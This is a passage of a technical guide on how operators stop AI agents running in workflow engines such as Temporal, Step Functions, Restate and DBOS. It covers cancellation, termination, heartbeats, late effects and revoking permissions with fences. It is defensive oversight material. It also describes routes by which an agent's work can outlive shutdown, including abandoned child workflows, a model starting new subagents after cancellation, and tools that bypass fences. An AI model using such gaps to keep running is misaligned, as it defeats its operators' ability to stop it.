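The history alone gives four outstanding items. Reconciliation adds two: the job whose activity closed too early and the job with no activity.

The program should read the cloud list first, then the histories. Under the procedure, Temporal records each identifier before the job exists, so any properly launched job in the cloud list should already be in a history. If the program read the histories first, a job launched between the two readings would look unrecorded. Histories that the engine has deleted can also cause false alarms, so the program should keep its own copy of old identifiers.

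A tool that skips the procedure may also skip the tag, so the operator should also search by the account that created each job, which the provider records itself. Google Cloud's *Manage jobs* includes the creator among a BigQuery job's details. If each agent has its own account, the operator can trace even an untagged job to an agent. The operator needs permissions broad enough for this search, and Google Cloud has one that covers jobs submitted by any user in the organisation.

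Each type of outside work needs its own list:

- for background processes, the members of the agent's cgroups on every worker
- for cloud jobs, each provider's job list in every account and region the agent can use
- for delayed or repeated work, cron tables, system timers and the schedules in other services
- for messages, the queues the agent can write to

Scheduler tables need particular care, because a command that runs at 3 a.m. won't appear in a process list at noon. Cron entries often also lack a tag. A team can keep an approved copy of each machine's table and investigate any difference from it.

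The comparison covers only the systems on the list. The credentials the team has issued to the agent are a good source for that list, since each one identifies a system where the agent could have started something. Running the comparison every hour, rather than only in an emergency, gives developers time to repair the tools that cause mismatches.

### Leases and expiring credentials

A lease is permission to run that expires unless someone renews it. It limits how long a job can continue after everyone has lost track of it. The activity that watches a job can also renew its lease, so a job with no watcher eventually stops.

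Suppose each test suite has a 15-minute lease that its activity renews every five minutes. If the last renewal is at 12:00, the suite has to stop by 12:15, even if no list includes it. Something close to the job, such as the cloud service or a supervisor on the rented machine, has to enforce this, because Temporal's own timeouts end the activity but not the suite.

Short leases can stop healthy jobs. If a Temporal outage lasts 20 minutes, activities may be unable to renew their leases, and every 15-minute lease could expire. A two-hour lease would survive the outage but leave a forgotten job running for up to two hours. Teams can use short leases for jobs that change live systems and longer ones for jobs that only read data.

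Expiring credentials are useful where no supervisor is available. If a cron script's password stops working after a day, the script may still start every night, but systems that check the password will refuse its requests. The script can still use the machine's processor and change local files. An expired credential doesn't undo a request that another system has already accepted, such as an email in a queue. Some systems check credentials only when a connection opens, so a connection that is already open may keep working.

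A lease or credential helps only if the job received it at launch and can't continue without it. Teams can make this more likely by giving workers only credentials that expire, so that even a tool that skips the recording step has to use one.

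## Cancelling the listed subtasks

An operator who has the list should stop the agent through the engine before killing any worker. If the operator kills a worker first, the engine treats the lost task as a failure and may run it again on another machine.

### What happens when someone kills a worker

Suppose an operator kills the worker running one of subagent A's log searches. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, the server doesn't detect lost tasks directly and relies on timeouts instead.

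A running activity sends the server periodic reports called heartbeats. If the search has a 30-second heartbeat timeout, the server times out the attempt 30 seconds after the last heartbeat and schedules another, which any worker polling the queue can pick up. Temporal's *Long-Running Activity* recommends saving progress in each heartbeat so the next attempt can continue from there. The agent may therefore lose very little work when someone kills its worker.

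Without a heartbeat timeout, the server can't retry until the Start-To-Close Timeout, the longest time it allows for one attempt, has passed. If that is 30 minutes, a search that began just before the kill will start again almost half an hour later, when the operator may think the agent is gone.

Limiting the activity to one attempt prevents the retry but doesn't stop the agent. The workflow code receives a timeout error, and an agent's code might well pass that error to the model, which could then search the logs some other way.

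A timeout doesn't stop running code either, so the old attempt may continue alongside the new one. According to Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*, the server discards the old attempt's result and rejects its next heartbeat. Four of Temporal's libraries, including those for Python and TypeScript, also cancel the old attempt about five seconds after a Heartbeat or Start-To-Close Timeout expires.

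Killing a worker makes more sense once the workflow has closed, because the server won't retry its activities. By then it may be the only way to stop an activity that ignores cancellation. The operator should first check whether the worker is running other agents' tasks.

### Cancellation and termination

Temporal offers two ways to stop a workflow. Cancellation records a request to stop, which the workflow's code may handle, delay or ignore. Termination closes the workflow without running its code again.

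| | Cancellation request | Termination |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow code | Runs again, and can clean up or carry on | Doesn't run again |
| Queued activity | Closes without running if the code cancels it | The server doesn't dispatch it |
| Running activity | Learns from a heartbeat if the code cancels it | Learns from a heartbeat that the workflow has closed |
| Timer | Ends if the code cancels it | Ends with the workflow |
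| Child workflow | Receives a request if the code passes one on | Depends on its parent close policy |
| Needs a working worker | Yes | No |

Temporal's libraries usually pass cancellation on to the work the workflow is waiting for, but a developer can shield some of it. When a cancellation request arrives, the server adds a WorkflowExecutionCancelRequested event and schedules a workflow task, as in the history posted in the forum thread *Workflow Cancellation not being applied*. Nothing else happens until a worker picks up that task, so an operator who has already switched off all the workers can request cancellation and see no effect.

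Suppose the checkout agent has its subagent, the restart and the ten-minute timer outstanding when the operator requests cancellation. Leaving out the workflow tasks, its history might continue like this:

| Event | What it records | Outstanding afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| WorkflowExecutionCancelRequested | The operator's request | Subagent, restart, timer |
| ActivityTaskCancelRequested | The code asks to cancel the restart | Subagent, restart, timer |
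| TimerCanceled | The timer has ended | Subagent, restart |
| RequestCancelExternalWorkflowExecutionInitiated | The code asks to cancel the subagent | Subagent, restart |
| ExternalWorkflowExecutionCancelRequested | The subagent has the request | Subagent, restart |
| ActivityTaskCanceled | The restart has accepted cancellation | Subagent |
| ActivityTaskScheduled | Cleanup: restore the test server's settings | Subagent, cleanup |
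| ChildWorkflowExecutionCanceled | The subagent has closed | Cleanup |
| ActivityTaskCompleted | The settings are back | Nothing |
| WorkflowExecutionCanceled | The agent has closed | Nothing |

The cleanup activity wasn't on the operator's list, because the agent started it after the cancellation request. Temporal's *Cancel a Workflow* shows how to write cleanup code in Go that runs in a separate context, which the cancellation doesn't affect. Nothing limits that code to cleanup, so a badly written agent could ask its model what to do about the cancellation and start another subagent.

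A workflow's final status doesn't reliably show whether cancellation worked. In Temporal's Go example, the cancelled activity returns normally with a message that it was cancelled. If all of a workflow's activities handle cancellation this way, the workflow can end with the status "Completed", as an uninterrupted one would.

A workflow can also close before its activities stop. In the forum thread *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, stuartccng described code that cancelled an activity and immediately received a cancellation error. The workflow then completed while the activity was still sending heartbeats. The reply recommended `WaitForCancellation`, which makes the workflow wait until the activity has accepted the cancellation request. With this setting, the workflow stays open if the activity never accepts the request.

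Cancellation is better when stopping halfway would do damage, for example by leaving a test server half configured. Termination is better when the agent is doing harm or nobody trusts its code, because cancellation gives that code another chance to run. An operator can also request cancellation, wait for a fixed time and then terminate whatever is still open.

### What happens to the children

Each child workflow has a parent close policy, which decides what happens to it when its parent closes. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* lists three:

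| Policy | Effect on the child when the parent closes |
|---|---|
| Terminate (the default) | The server terminates it |
| Request Cancel | The server sends it a cancellation request |
| Abandon | None |

Temporal's definition of the policy lists completion, failure and timeout as ways for the parent to close. The server also applies it when someone cancels or terminates the parent, provided the parent closes.

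The policy takes effect only when the parent closes. In the forum thread *Canceling Child Workflow Execution*, a developer expected the Terminate policy to stop two children when a timer fired in their parents. One child was terminated after its parent completed, but the other was still running because its parent was too. To stop a child while the parent continues, someone has to cancel or terminate the child directly.

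The developer chooses the policy separately for each child, so one agent can have children with all three. Suppose the agent from the earlier listing has ten outstanding subtasks. Subagent B has the Abandon policy, while A and A's own subagent, A2, have the default. If the operator terminates the agent, the ten items divide like this:

| Items | State after the server has applied the policies |
|---|---|
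| A, A2 and the ten-minute timer | Closed |
| The restart, two log searches and A2's model call | No longer outstanding in the engine, but may still be running on workers |
| B, its database query and its five-minute timer | Unaffected |

B could continue for weeks and start subagents of its own. The describe call for the agent includes each pending child's policy, so the operator can find out beforehand that B will keep running.

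Request Cancel works well for subagents that need to clean up. If the operator terminates the parent agent, they receive a cancellation request and can restore whatever they changed. The parent can't start replacements, because its code no longer runs.

### How an activity learns that it should stop

The server delivers a cancellation request to a running activity only in its reply to the activity's next heartbeat. An activity that never sends heartbeats won't receive the request from the server, and heartbeats from a local activity do nothing.

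The worker also holds back most heartbeats to reduce traffic. After sending one, it waits for a throttle interval before sending the next, even if the activity's code reports progress every second. With the default settings, Temporal calculates the interval as follows:

```
with a heartbeat timeout:     min(0.8 × heartbeat timeout, 60 s)
without a heartbeat timeout:  30 s
```

| Heartbeat timeout | Longest delay from throttling |
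|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 1 minute | 48 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 60 seconds |
| None | 30 seconds |

One developer tested this with an activity that called the heartbeat function every second and had a 2-minute heartbeat timeout. After the developer cancelled the workflow, the activity kept printing messages for 30 to 50 seconds, although the developer had expected it to stop within one. Eighty per cent of two minutes is 96 seconds, so the 60-second maximum interval applied. A request that arrives at a random point in a 60-second interval waits 30 seconds on average, and the reported delays fit that.

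These figures assume that the code calls the heartbeat function often. Temporal warns that if the code calls it only every five minutes, cancellation can take up to five minutes to arrive. This delay is common with model calls, because the code may wait several minutes for a single reply. A developer can send heartbeats from a background task during the wait and abandon the model request when cancellation arrives. In asynchronous Python code, a blocking call such as `time.sleep` keeps the activity from receiving the cancellation until the call returns.

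Shortening the heartbeat timeout speeds up cancellation but can cause false timeouts. In the forum thread *How to set heartbeat timeout to handle heart beats and cancellation*, a developer with a 5-second timeout saw random heartbeat failures, although the activity reported every second. Throttling may explain the failures, because the worker would have sent a heartbeat only every four seconds, and a delay of just over a second could then trigger the timeout. Each false timeout can start a second copy of the activity.

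A better way to speed up cancellation is to lower the maximum throttle interval in the worker's options and leave the heartbeat timeout unchanged. With a 2-minute timeout and a 5-second maximum, cancellation arrives within about five seconds, and a brief network problem doesn't cause a retry. This increases traffic, since five hundred activities would send 100 heartbeats a second instead of about eight.

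An activity can ignore a cancellation request it receives. In Temporal's Go library, it can also keep sending heartbeats, so a last-heartbeat time that keeps advancing is a sign that the activity is still running. Repeating the request doesn't help, because Temporal delivers a cancellation request to an activity only once. If the activity ignores it, the operator has to close the workflow and kill the process.

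### An order of operations

1. **Save the list.** For each workflow, record the workflow ID, the first and current run IDs and the parent close policy. Also save the identifiers of any cloud jobs or remote tasks.
2. **Stop the sources of new work.** Pause the agent's schedules, disable its cron entries and stop the programs that start agents from queued messages.
3. **Close parents before children.** Start with the agent and work down through its subagents.
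4. **Close the remaining work by name.** This includes abandoned children, workflows started through a client, standalone activities, Nexus operations and outside jobs.
5. **List everything again.** Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing is left.

The list comes first because closing the agent starts its retention period, and on some installations the history will be gone a day later. For the checkout agent, the commands for steps 2 to 4 might be:

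```
temporal schedule toggle --schedule-id checkout-0412/page-check \
  --pause --reason "Stopping the agent"

temporal workflow cancel --workflow-id checkout-0412

temporal workflow terminate --workflow-id checkout-0412 \
  --reason "Still open two minutes after cancellation"

temporal workflow terminate --workflow-id checkout-0412/database-1 \
  --reason "Abandoned child of a stopped agent"
```

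The operator runs the third command only if the agent is still open. Two minutes is a reasonable deadline if every activity receives the cancellation within 60 seconds and cleanup takes less than a minute. An agent with longer cleanup needs a later deadline.

These commands leave out the run ID, so they apply to the current run. If the operator supplied the run ID from an old list and the agent had since continued as new, the request would fail and the new run would keep going. But if an unrelated agent has reused the workflow ID, a command without a run ID would apply to that agent's run. To prevent this, the operator can supply the first run's ID in a separate field in Temporal's API, and the server will reject the request if the current run belongs to a different chain.

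Temporal's cancel and terminate commands also accept a search query, so an operator could close the whole tree with one command. But the server may then close a child before its parent, and the search can miss subagents that aren't in the index yet. The query is more useful in step 5, for closing anything left over.

Reset is the wrong tool for stopping an agent, because Temporal terminates the current run only to start a new one.

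### Why parents come first

Suppose the operator cancels subagent B while the agent is still open. The agent's code receives an error about B and passes it to the model, which starts a new subagent to retry the task. The operator cancels that one too, and the model starts another. Retry settings can cause the same loop without a model.

Closing the agent's run before cancelling its subtasks prevents it from requesting new ones. The server starts a child only after storing a request in the parent's history, and it accepts such requests only from a workflow task of an open run. A closed run gets no more workflow tasks, and the server rejects commands from a worker that was still finishing one, so the set of children the run has requested can no longer change.

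The same argument applies to each level of the tree. Once the agent has closed, its set of subagents, here A and B, is fixed. Once A and B have closed, their sets of subagents are fixed too. If the operator works from the bottom up instead, any parent that is still open can add subagents to a level the operator has just cleared.

An agent could in theory start subagents faster than the operator can stop them if each new subagent immediately starts another with the Abandon policy. Shutting down the workers that run workflow code would prevent this, because no subagent could then send a request to start another. Termination doesn't need those workers, so the operator could terminate the whole tree before restarting the workers, though none of the workflows could clean up first.

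The argument covers only child workflows of a run that has closed. Several kinds of work can still appear afterwards:

- A child with the Abandon policy may start after its parent closes if the parent had already requested it.
- A running activity can use an ordinary client to start a workflow, a schedule or a standalone activity.
- The agent may have continued as new just before the operator closed it, or a program may start a new run under the same workflow ID.
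- A cloud job or remote agent can start more work of its own.

The second case is the most likely for an agent whose tools can run arbitrary code, so the operator should wait until the old activities have stopped before treating an empty list as final.

### Stopping agents in other engines

Other engines have similar commands, but an operator used to Temporal could easily misjudge the scope of each one. The table also includes Restate, a durable engine that calls each execution an invocation.

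| Engine and command | Step in progress | Nested executions |
|---|---|---|
| Step Functions, StopExecution | The engine tries to cancel jobs it was waiting for | The engine tries to stop children started with `.sync` |
| Azure Durable Functions, terminate | Runs to completion | Run to completion |
| Restate, cancel | Finishes, then the code receives an error | Cancelled, except one-way and delayed calls |
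| Restate, kill | Stops without cleanup | Killed, with the same exceptions |
| DBOS, CancelWorkflow | Finishes | Continue unless the caller adds an option |

#### Step Functions

When someone stops a parent that is waiting for a `.sync` child, Step Functions calls StopExecution on the child. AWS describes this as a best-effort attempt that can fail because of a temporary outage or because the parent's role lacks permission. Step Functions makes the same attempt when one branch of a Parallel state fails and it abandons the others. In that case, if the attempt to stop the log-reading subagent failed, the subagent would keep running without a parent, even though nobody had tried to stop the agent.

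AWS doesn't describe any such attempt for children that the parent didn't wait for, so the operator has to stop them by ARN. The reply to a successful request doesn't include those ARNs. According to AWS's *StopExecution*, it contains only the time of the stop. Express workflows don't support the call, so the operator has to wait up to five minutes for them to end.

Encryption can cause a stop request to fail in an emergency. If an execution's data is encrypted with a customer's own key, a caller who gives a reason for the stop needs permission to use that key. On AWS, a caller without this permission can still stop the execution by leaving the `error` and `cause` fields empty.

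#### Airflow

Killing a worker is no better as a way to cancel a task in Airflow, which also fails or retries the task once its heartbeats stop. The scheduler reports such a task as a "zombie job", and wolfier posted an example log from June 2025 with a bug report.

An operator should instead mark the task or the whole DAG run as failed through the web interface or the API. The supervisor then stops the task's process when the server rejects its next heartbeat. A time limit on the DAG run has a similar effect, and Apache Airflow says the process would probably receive SIGTERM, a signal that lets a program clean up before it exits. Neither method stops child DAG runs, which are separate, so the operator has to mark each one as failed.

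#### Azure Durable Functions

Microsoft's *Manage orchestration instances* states that termination doesn't currently propagate. If the checkout agent ran on Durable Functions, both subagents and the restart would run to completion even if the operator terminated the agent. The operator would have to terminate each subagent by its own ID and could not stop the restart through the engine.

Termination also waits in a queue with the workflow's other operations, so the operator has to check the status to find out when it takes effect. Durable Functions can suspend a workflow too, which is useful while the operator is deciding what to do. A suspended agent's code doesn't run, and someone can resume the agent later.

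#### Restate

According to Restate's *Managing Invocations*, cancellation reaches the lowest calls in the tree first, so that they can undo their changes, and then moves up so that each parent can do the same. This order suits a chain of business transactions, but a parent can handle the cancellation error differently and carry on. Closing parents first avoids that risk.

In Restate's example, a program charges a customer and can refund the payment. If cancellation arrives during the charge, the charge finishes first. The program then receives the cancellation error and makes the refund, so the customer sees both a charge and a refund for the cancelled order.

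One-way and delayed calls aren't part of the tree. If the checkout agent had used a delayed call to send an email the next morning, neither cancelling nor killing the agent would prevent the email. The operator would need to cancel that call using its own invocation ID.

#### DBOS

According to *Workflow Management*, the manual for DBOS's Go library, an ordinary cancellation changes a workflow's status to `CANCELLED` even if a step is still running. The workflow stops only when it reaches its next durable operation, such as another step. If the workflow is sleeping, it stops only after its sleep ends.

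Child workflows keep running after their parent is cancelled unless the caller adds `WithCancelChildren`, which cancels descendants at every level. Developers can also cancel a workflow through the context it was started from. A running step can then detect the cancellation and return early, and a sleep ends immediately.

Anyone with access can resume a cancelled DBOS workflow from its last completed step. If several people are handling an incident, they should agree not to resume anything until the final listing is empty.

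### Remote tools and agents

An agent often sends work to services through an open standard such as Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools, or Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents communicate with each other. Both have a cancel operation, but neither guarantees that the remote work stops.

Under the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a client cancels an ordinary request over HTTP by closing the response stream. If the client and tool run on the same machine and communicate through standard input and output, the client sends a cancellation notice instead.

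Longer jobs can use an extension in which the server replies with a task ID and the client asks for the result later. To cancel one of these tasks, the client sends a separate `tasks/cancel` request. The extension's specification requires the server to acknowledge the request but doesn't require it to stop the work. The task may still have the status `working` after the acknowledgement, and may later finish as `completed`.

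The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the `tasks/cancel` request, but an operator who is stopping an agent needs that record kept. The activity that made the call should keep the task ID, send `tasks/cancel` when it receives its own cancellation, and check the task's status until the server reports a final one. If a task ends as `completed`, its external effects probably happened.

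A workflow that loses a task ID can't look it up, because the extension has no way to list tasks. Chang and McCaffrey (2026) explain in *Tasks Extension* that an earlier version had a `tasks/list` method, but many servers couldn't reliably tell which tasks belonged to which caller. The server also chooses the ID and must create the task before returning that ID, so the workflow can't record it in advance as it can for some cloud jobs. If the worker dies before saving the server's reply, the task exists but the agent's operator has no ID to cancel it with.

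A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes a way to list tasks, but cancelling them is less certain. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference for one implementation, a client can expect no more updates about a cancelled task if the agent supports cancellation. The remote agent's tools or subagents may still be running after the updates stop. Cancelling a task also doesn't affect other agents that have already used its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap by tracking which agents have read what.

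## Checking that cancelled work has stopped

After closing an agent's workflows, an operator still has to check that the agent's tools have stopped acting on other systems. A closed status shows only that the engine is no longer waiting for anything from the work. Code on a worker may still be running, and requests it has already sent may still be in transit. Either can cause a late effect, which is an effect on another system that occurs after the operator has heard that the work stopped.

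### What a closed status establishes

| What the history shows | What the operator can conclude | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityTaskCompleted | A worker reported a result | Background work that the activity launched may continue |
| ActivityTaskCanceled | The activity never ran, or a worker reported that it accepted cancellation | Background work that the activity launched may continue |
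| ActivityTaskTimedOut | The server stopped waiting | The activity's own code may continue |
| The run closed while the activity was outstanding | The server won't accept a result | The activity's own code may continue |

The agent's messages about cancellation can be weaker evidence than any of these events. Temporal's *ActivityCancellationType* lists three settings for cancelling an activity. With `TRY_CANCEL`, the library sends a request and immediately reports the activity to the workflow code as cancelled. With `ABANDON`, it reports the same thing without sending a request. Only `WAIT_CANCELLATION_COMPLETED` waits for the activity to end. If an agent writes "log search cancelled" under either of the first two settings, it has no evidence that the search stopped.

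The server's description of a closed workflow can still list pending activities. In the 2021 forum thread *Problems cancelling a running activity from parent workflow*, the description of a completed workflow showed a pending activity in the state `CancelRequested`, along with the time of its last heartbeat. It's therefore worth requesting each workflow's description again after it closes.

Worker logs can show when an activity was told to stop. According to Temporal, the activity receives a cancellation error with the message `NOT_FOUND` if its workflow has closed, or `TIMED_OUT` if the server has timed it out. Since the code may ignore this error, the operator also needs a log entry showing that the function returned.

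### Late effects in controlled tests

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, measured what happens to a tool's effect when a program restarts, cancels work or reaches a deadline. Each test is a small program that isolates one of these controls. It doesn't use a language model, because the tests concern the surrounding software. To represent the effect, the program adds a line to a log at the point where a real tool could no longer take back its action. Khan defined failure beforehand, so each test has a yes-or-no result.

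Khan tested Temporal on a local development server, using server version 1.31.2 and Python library version 1.30.0. Khan limited each activity to one attempt, so automatic retries couldn't explain a late or repeated effect. The results were the same across repeated runs and in two environments, which covered server versions 1.31.1 and 1.31.2.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replay the history on a new worker | The recorded effect happened only once |
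| Cancel a blocking activity that sends no heartbeats | The effect landed after the caller saw the cancellation |
| Cancel the same activity with heartbeats | No effect |
| Let an activity run past its Start-To-Close Timeout | The effect landed after the caller saw the timeout |

In the replay test, an activity produced its effect, then the workflow waited for a message. Khan shut down the worker, delivered the message and started a new worker, which replayed the full history and used the activity's recorded result. The test doesn't cover a crash after the effect but before the worker reports the result, in which case Temporal would normally run the activity again.

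The two cancellation tests differ only in the heartbeats, so the heartbeats very likely explain the different results. Even with heartbeats, an activity can still act after cancellation is requested but before the request reaches it.

In the timeout test, the Python library's log recorded that the activity completed after it had timed out. An operator who read only the event history would have missed this. The library tries to cancel timed-out code, but the cancellation can come too late to prevent an effect, and code that blocks a thread may not respond to it.

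#### Agent frameworks

Khan ran similar tests on six agent frameworks:

| Framework | Cancel a blocking tool on a separate thread | Cancel an asynchronous tool | Reach a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Late effect | No effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23 | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Late effect | No effect | Late effect |
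| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Late effect | No effect | No late effect from asynchronous tools; rejects the setting for synchronous ones |
| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Late effect | No result | The caller waits past the deadline and the effect lands |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Doesn't apply | Late effect | Late effect |

Whether a cancelled tool stops depends more on how the tool runs than on the framework. Python can interrupt an asynchronous function while it waits for something, but it can't safely interrupt a function that is blocking a thread. A developer who moves a tool to a thread, perhaps because a library requires it, can therefore introduce late effects without changing what the tool does. In LangGraph.js, even the asynchronous tool had a late effect, because JavaScript can't interrupt a promise, the object it uses to represent work in progress.

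The deadline results show that frameworks can avoid some of these problems. The OpenAI Agents SDK does not let developers set its built-in timeout on a synchronous tool, so they learn of the problem before the agent runs. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in run timeout in these versions, and Khan tested them with a deadline set in Python.

The frameworks also differed on replay, where both versions of LangGraph repeated an effect that came before a pause, while LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK kept the completed work.

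#### What the tests can't show about frequency

These tests show that late effects can occur, but not how often. Khan built each program to make the failure visible. Its frequency in a real system depends on how many tools block a thread, how long they run and how often someone cancels them, none of which the tests measured. Newer versions of the frameworks may also behave differently.

Khan also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found two direct reports of cancellation failures. In one, part of a LangGraph program didn't stop after a cancellation. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout. These reports confirm that users encounter the problem, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many cancellations took place. People may also miss late effects because they have already been told that the work stopped.

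### Idle workers and messages in transit

The operator may find two workers idle while a message from the first to the second is still waiting in a queue. The second worker will start again when it reads the message. Termination detection is the problem of recognising when such a system has finished. Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026) state in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra’s Termination Detection Algorithm* that a system has finished when every process is passive and no messages are in transit.

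Dijkstra and Scholten (1979), in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, solved the problem for work that begins on one machine and spreads as machines delegate subtasks. An agent's work spreads in much the same way. In their scheme, each message must eventually get a signal in return, and each machine keeps two counts:

```
C = messages received − signals returned
D = messages sent − signals received
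```

A machine with work left to do keeps *C* above zero. It may return a signal only if:

```
C > 1, or (C = 1 and D = 0)
```

A machine therefore sends its last signal only after it has received signals for all the work it delegated. This last signal goes to the machine that first gave it work.

Suppose the checkout agent and its subagents followed this scheme. The agent delegates work to A and B, and A delegates some of its work to A2:

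| Moment | Agent's *D* | A's *D* |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends work to A and B | 2 | 0 |
| A sends work to A2 | 2 | 1 |
| A finishes its own part | 2 | 1 |
| B finishes and returns a signal | 1 | 1 |
| A2 finishes and returns a signal | 1 | 0 |
| A returns its signal | 0 | 0 |

A's message to A2 counts toward the agent's *D* as soon as A sends it, so *D* can't reach zero while the message is in transit, even if every machine is idle.

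A *D* of zero at the agent is enough to show that all the work has ended. Here, a machine counts as busy if either of its counts is above zero. If each busy machine is linked to the machine that first gave it work, the links form a tree with the agent at the top. Each link stands for at least one message without a signal, so when the agent's *D* is zero, no links leave the agent and no other machine is busy.

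Temporal workflows can come close to this scheme if each one stays open until its activities have accepted cancellation and its children have closed. Its closing event then serves as the last signal. The scheme fails if there is an abandoned child or a background process, because the parent can close while that work continues.

#### Machines that stop responding

Dijkstra and Scholten's scheme doesn't handle crashes. Fokkink and colleagues handle them with a different method, in which machines in a ring pass round a token. Each machine adds the number of messages it has sent minus the number it has received to a running total, and passes the token on only when it is idle. The work has ended if the total is zero and no message could have overtaken the token and distorted the count.

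Their version tolerates any number of crashes, but it needs a failure detector that eventually reports every crash and never reports a slow machine as crashed. Engineers can build such a detector if they know an upper limit on network delays. The method also assumes that a crashed machine never comes back. Such methods are easy to get wrong, and an automated check of all possible sequences of events in a model exposed a subtle bug in their earlier published version.

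Workers often restart after a crash. Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal show in *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model* that termination detection is impossible in an asynchronous system whose processes can crash and recover. An operator therefore can't treat a worker's silence as evidence that its work has ended. The operator can prevent the worker from returning by shutting down its machine through the cloud provider and disabling automatic restarts.

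### Checking whether a withdrawn permission still works

Cancelled work can still have effects later, even when no processes are busy and no messages are in transit. For example, a cron entry might start a job tomorrow, or a provider might complete a reservation the agent made today. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, therefore ask whether anything can still act on a permission the operator has withdrawn.

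In their counterexample, one remote worker handles work under two separate permissions, A and B. Work under A puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then gets a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes the access token and detects that the local process has exited. But the queue has already accepted the message, so the worker can still turn the reservation into a real effect, such as a purchase. Killing the worker would prevent that, but it would also stop legitimate work under B.

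Their protocol for withdrawing permission A has five main steps:

1. Retire A in a central ledger, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
2. Install a fence at every service that can carry out an effect. The fence rejects later requests that rely on A.
3. Account for everything that could still use A, including tasks, credentials, timers and reservations.
4. Match every message sent under A with its outcome: accepted, rejected or expired.
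5. Let shared work continue only if B is enough to authorise it and the records now show B as its permission.

A service may accept a request after step 1 but before its own fence is in place. Zhu and Wang allow this if the service provides a receipt showing that it accepted the request before the fence. In simplified form, the final check is:

```
for every service p and every accepted effect k that relied on A
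and was still unsettled when A was retired, or came later:
    p accepted k before p installed its fence
    p has a receipt for k

messages sent under A = messages with a recorded outcome
```

The last line compares the identifiers of individual messages, not totals, because a missing message and a duplicate could cancel out in a total.

#### Three verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | The evidence is complete, and nothing can cause a new effect under A |
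| Not quiescent | The evidence identifies work that remains, or an effect that got past a fence |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and there is no known remaining work |

If any work is known to remain, the verdict is "not quiescent", even if evidence about other work is missing. For example, this is the verdict when one job is running and another service is unreachable. An indeterminate verdict never becomes "quiescent" just because time has passed.

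Zhu and Wang prove that no method of checking can safely return "quiescent" for a service that offers neither a complete inventory of its work nor a fence. Such a service might have no work left, or it might have a delayed callback that will cause an effect tomorrow. The evidence available outside the service is identical in both cases, so any method must return the same verdict for both. "Quiescent" would be wrong in the second case. "Indeterminate" is the only verdict that avoids a false assurance, although it means the first case can't be confirmed as safe.

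An inventory would reveal the callback, and a fence would make it harmless. An expiry date that the service enforces can also be enough if it covers all the work the agent started there. The operator may have good reasons to think a callback is unlikely, but should enter that in the incident record as a judgement about risk.

#### Assumptions behind the proof

Zhu and Wang prove that a quiescent verdict is correct under nine assumptions, some of which are hard to meet. The list of services must include every route to a protected effect, and each such effect must pass through a fence. The records must show which permission each piece of work relied on. Messages need unique identifiers, and fences must survive restarts. Zhu and Wang need two further assumptions to guarantee that the process eventually finishes, because a service that stays offline can delay a verdict forever.

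An agent that can run shell commands could easily break the first of these assumptions by contacting a service that nobody listed. The proof also covers only new effects under one permission. It doesn't show that the whole system is idle or reverse a purchase that a provider accepted before installing its fence.

#### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a local ledger with a separate worker process. The "effects" were harmless records, and the test contacted no outside services. In the central comparison, the worker had already scheduled an effect before anyone intervened. It then acknowledged a cancellation and attempted the effect anyway:

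| Intervention | Cases | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation, with the permission retired but no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, with the permission retired and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |

The fence also held after a restart and against a process with an outdated copy of the ledger. The other ten cases included missing evidence, messages in transit and moving work to another permission. All 17 cases produced the expected result. A separately written checker gave the same results and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

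The central comparison supports the claim that the fence, rather than the cancellation, prevents the late effect. But it has only five cases, and the researchers designed both the protocol and the tests. The tests show that their implementation follows the design, but not that the protocol would work with a real cloud provider or that many providers could supply the evidence it needs.

Khan built a fence that works with existing agent frameworks. Each tool must get permission from a separate program before acting, and that program refuses requests from a cancelled run. The tool's code may keep running, but the refused action doesn't happen. In Khan's tests, the fence blocked late effects on all six frameworks. It can't recall a request it has already released, and it doesn't cover a tool that bypasses it. Khan also tested Linux network restrictions, which block such a tool's outside connections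 but not its effects through shared files.

### A checklist for each type of subtask

An operator can similarly mark each item on the saved list as running, unknown or stopped. If any item is running, the agent is still running. If no item is known to be running but at least one is unknown, the agent's status is unknown. The agent has stopped only when every item has stopped.

For an activity that sends heartbeats, a reasonable waiting time is:

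```
wait = time between heartbeat calls + throttle interval + cleanup time
```

The operator should allow 98 seconds if the code calls the heartbeat function every 20 seconds, the throttle interval is 48 seconds, and cleanup takes up to 30 seconds. If the worker hasn't reported that the work has ended by then, the next step is to inspect the worker itself.

This formula doesn't work for an activity without heartbeats, and the Start-To-Close Timeout is no substitute. The operator needs a limit that applies to the code itself, such as a timeout on its web request.

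A process may have sent a request just before it was killed, so for any subtask with outside effects, the operator should also check the service that would have received the request. The rows below for queues, remote tasks and credentials draw on the evidence that Zhu and Wang require for each type of endpoint.

| Subtask | Evidence that it has stopped | How long to wait | Report "unknown" if |
|---|---|---|---|
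| Timer | The run that set it has closed | No wait after the run closes | The run's status is unavailable |
| Child workflow | Its current run has closed, and everything it started has passed its own check | The deadline for cleanup, then terminate it | Part of its history or a later run is unreadable |
| Queued activity | Its workflow has closed, and the worker logs show no start | Until the logs are up to date | A worker may have picked it up just before the workflow closed |
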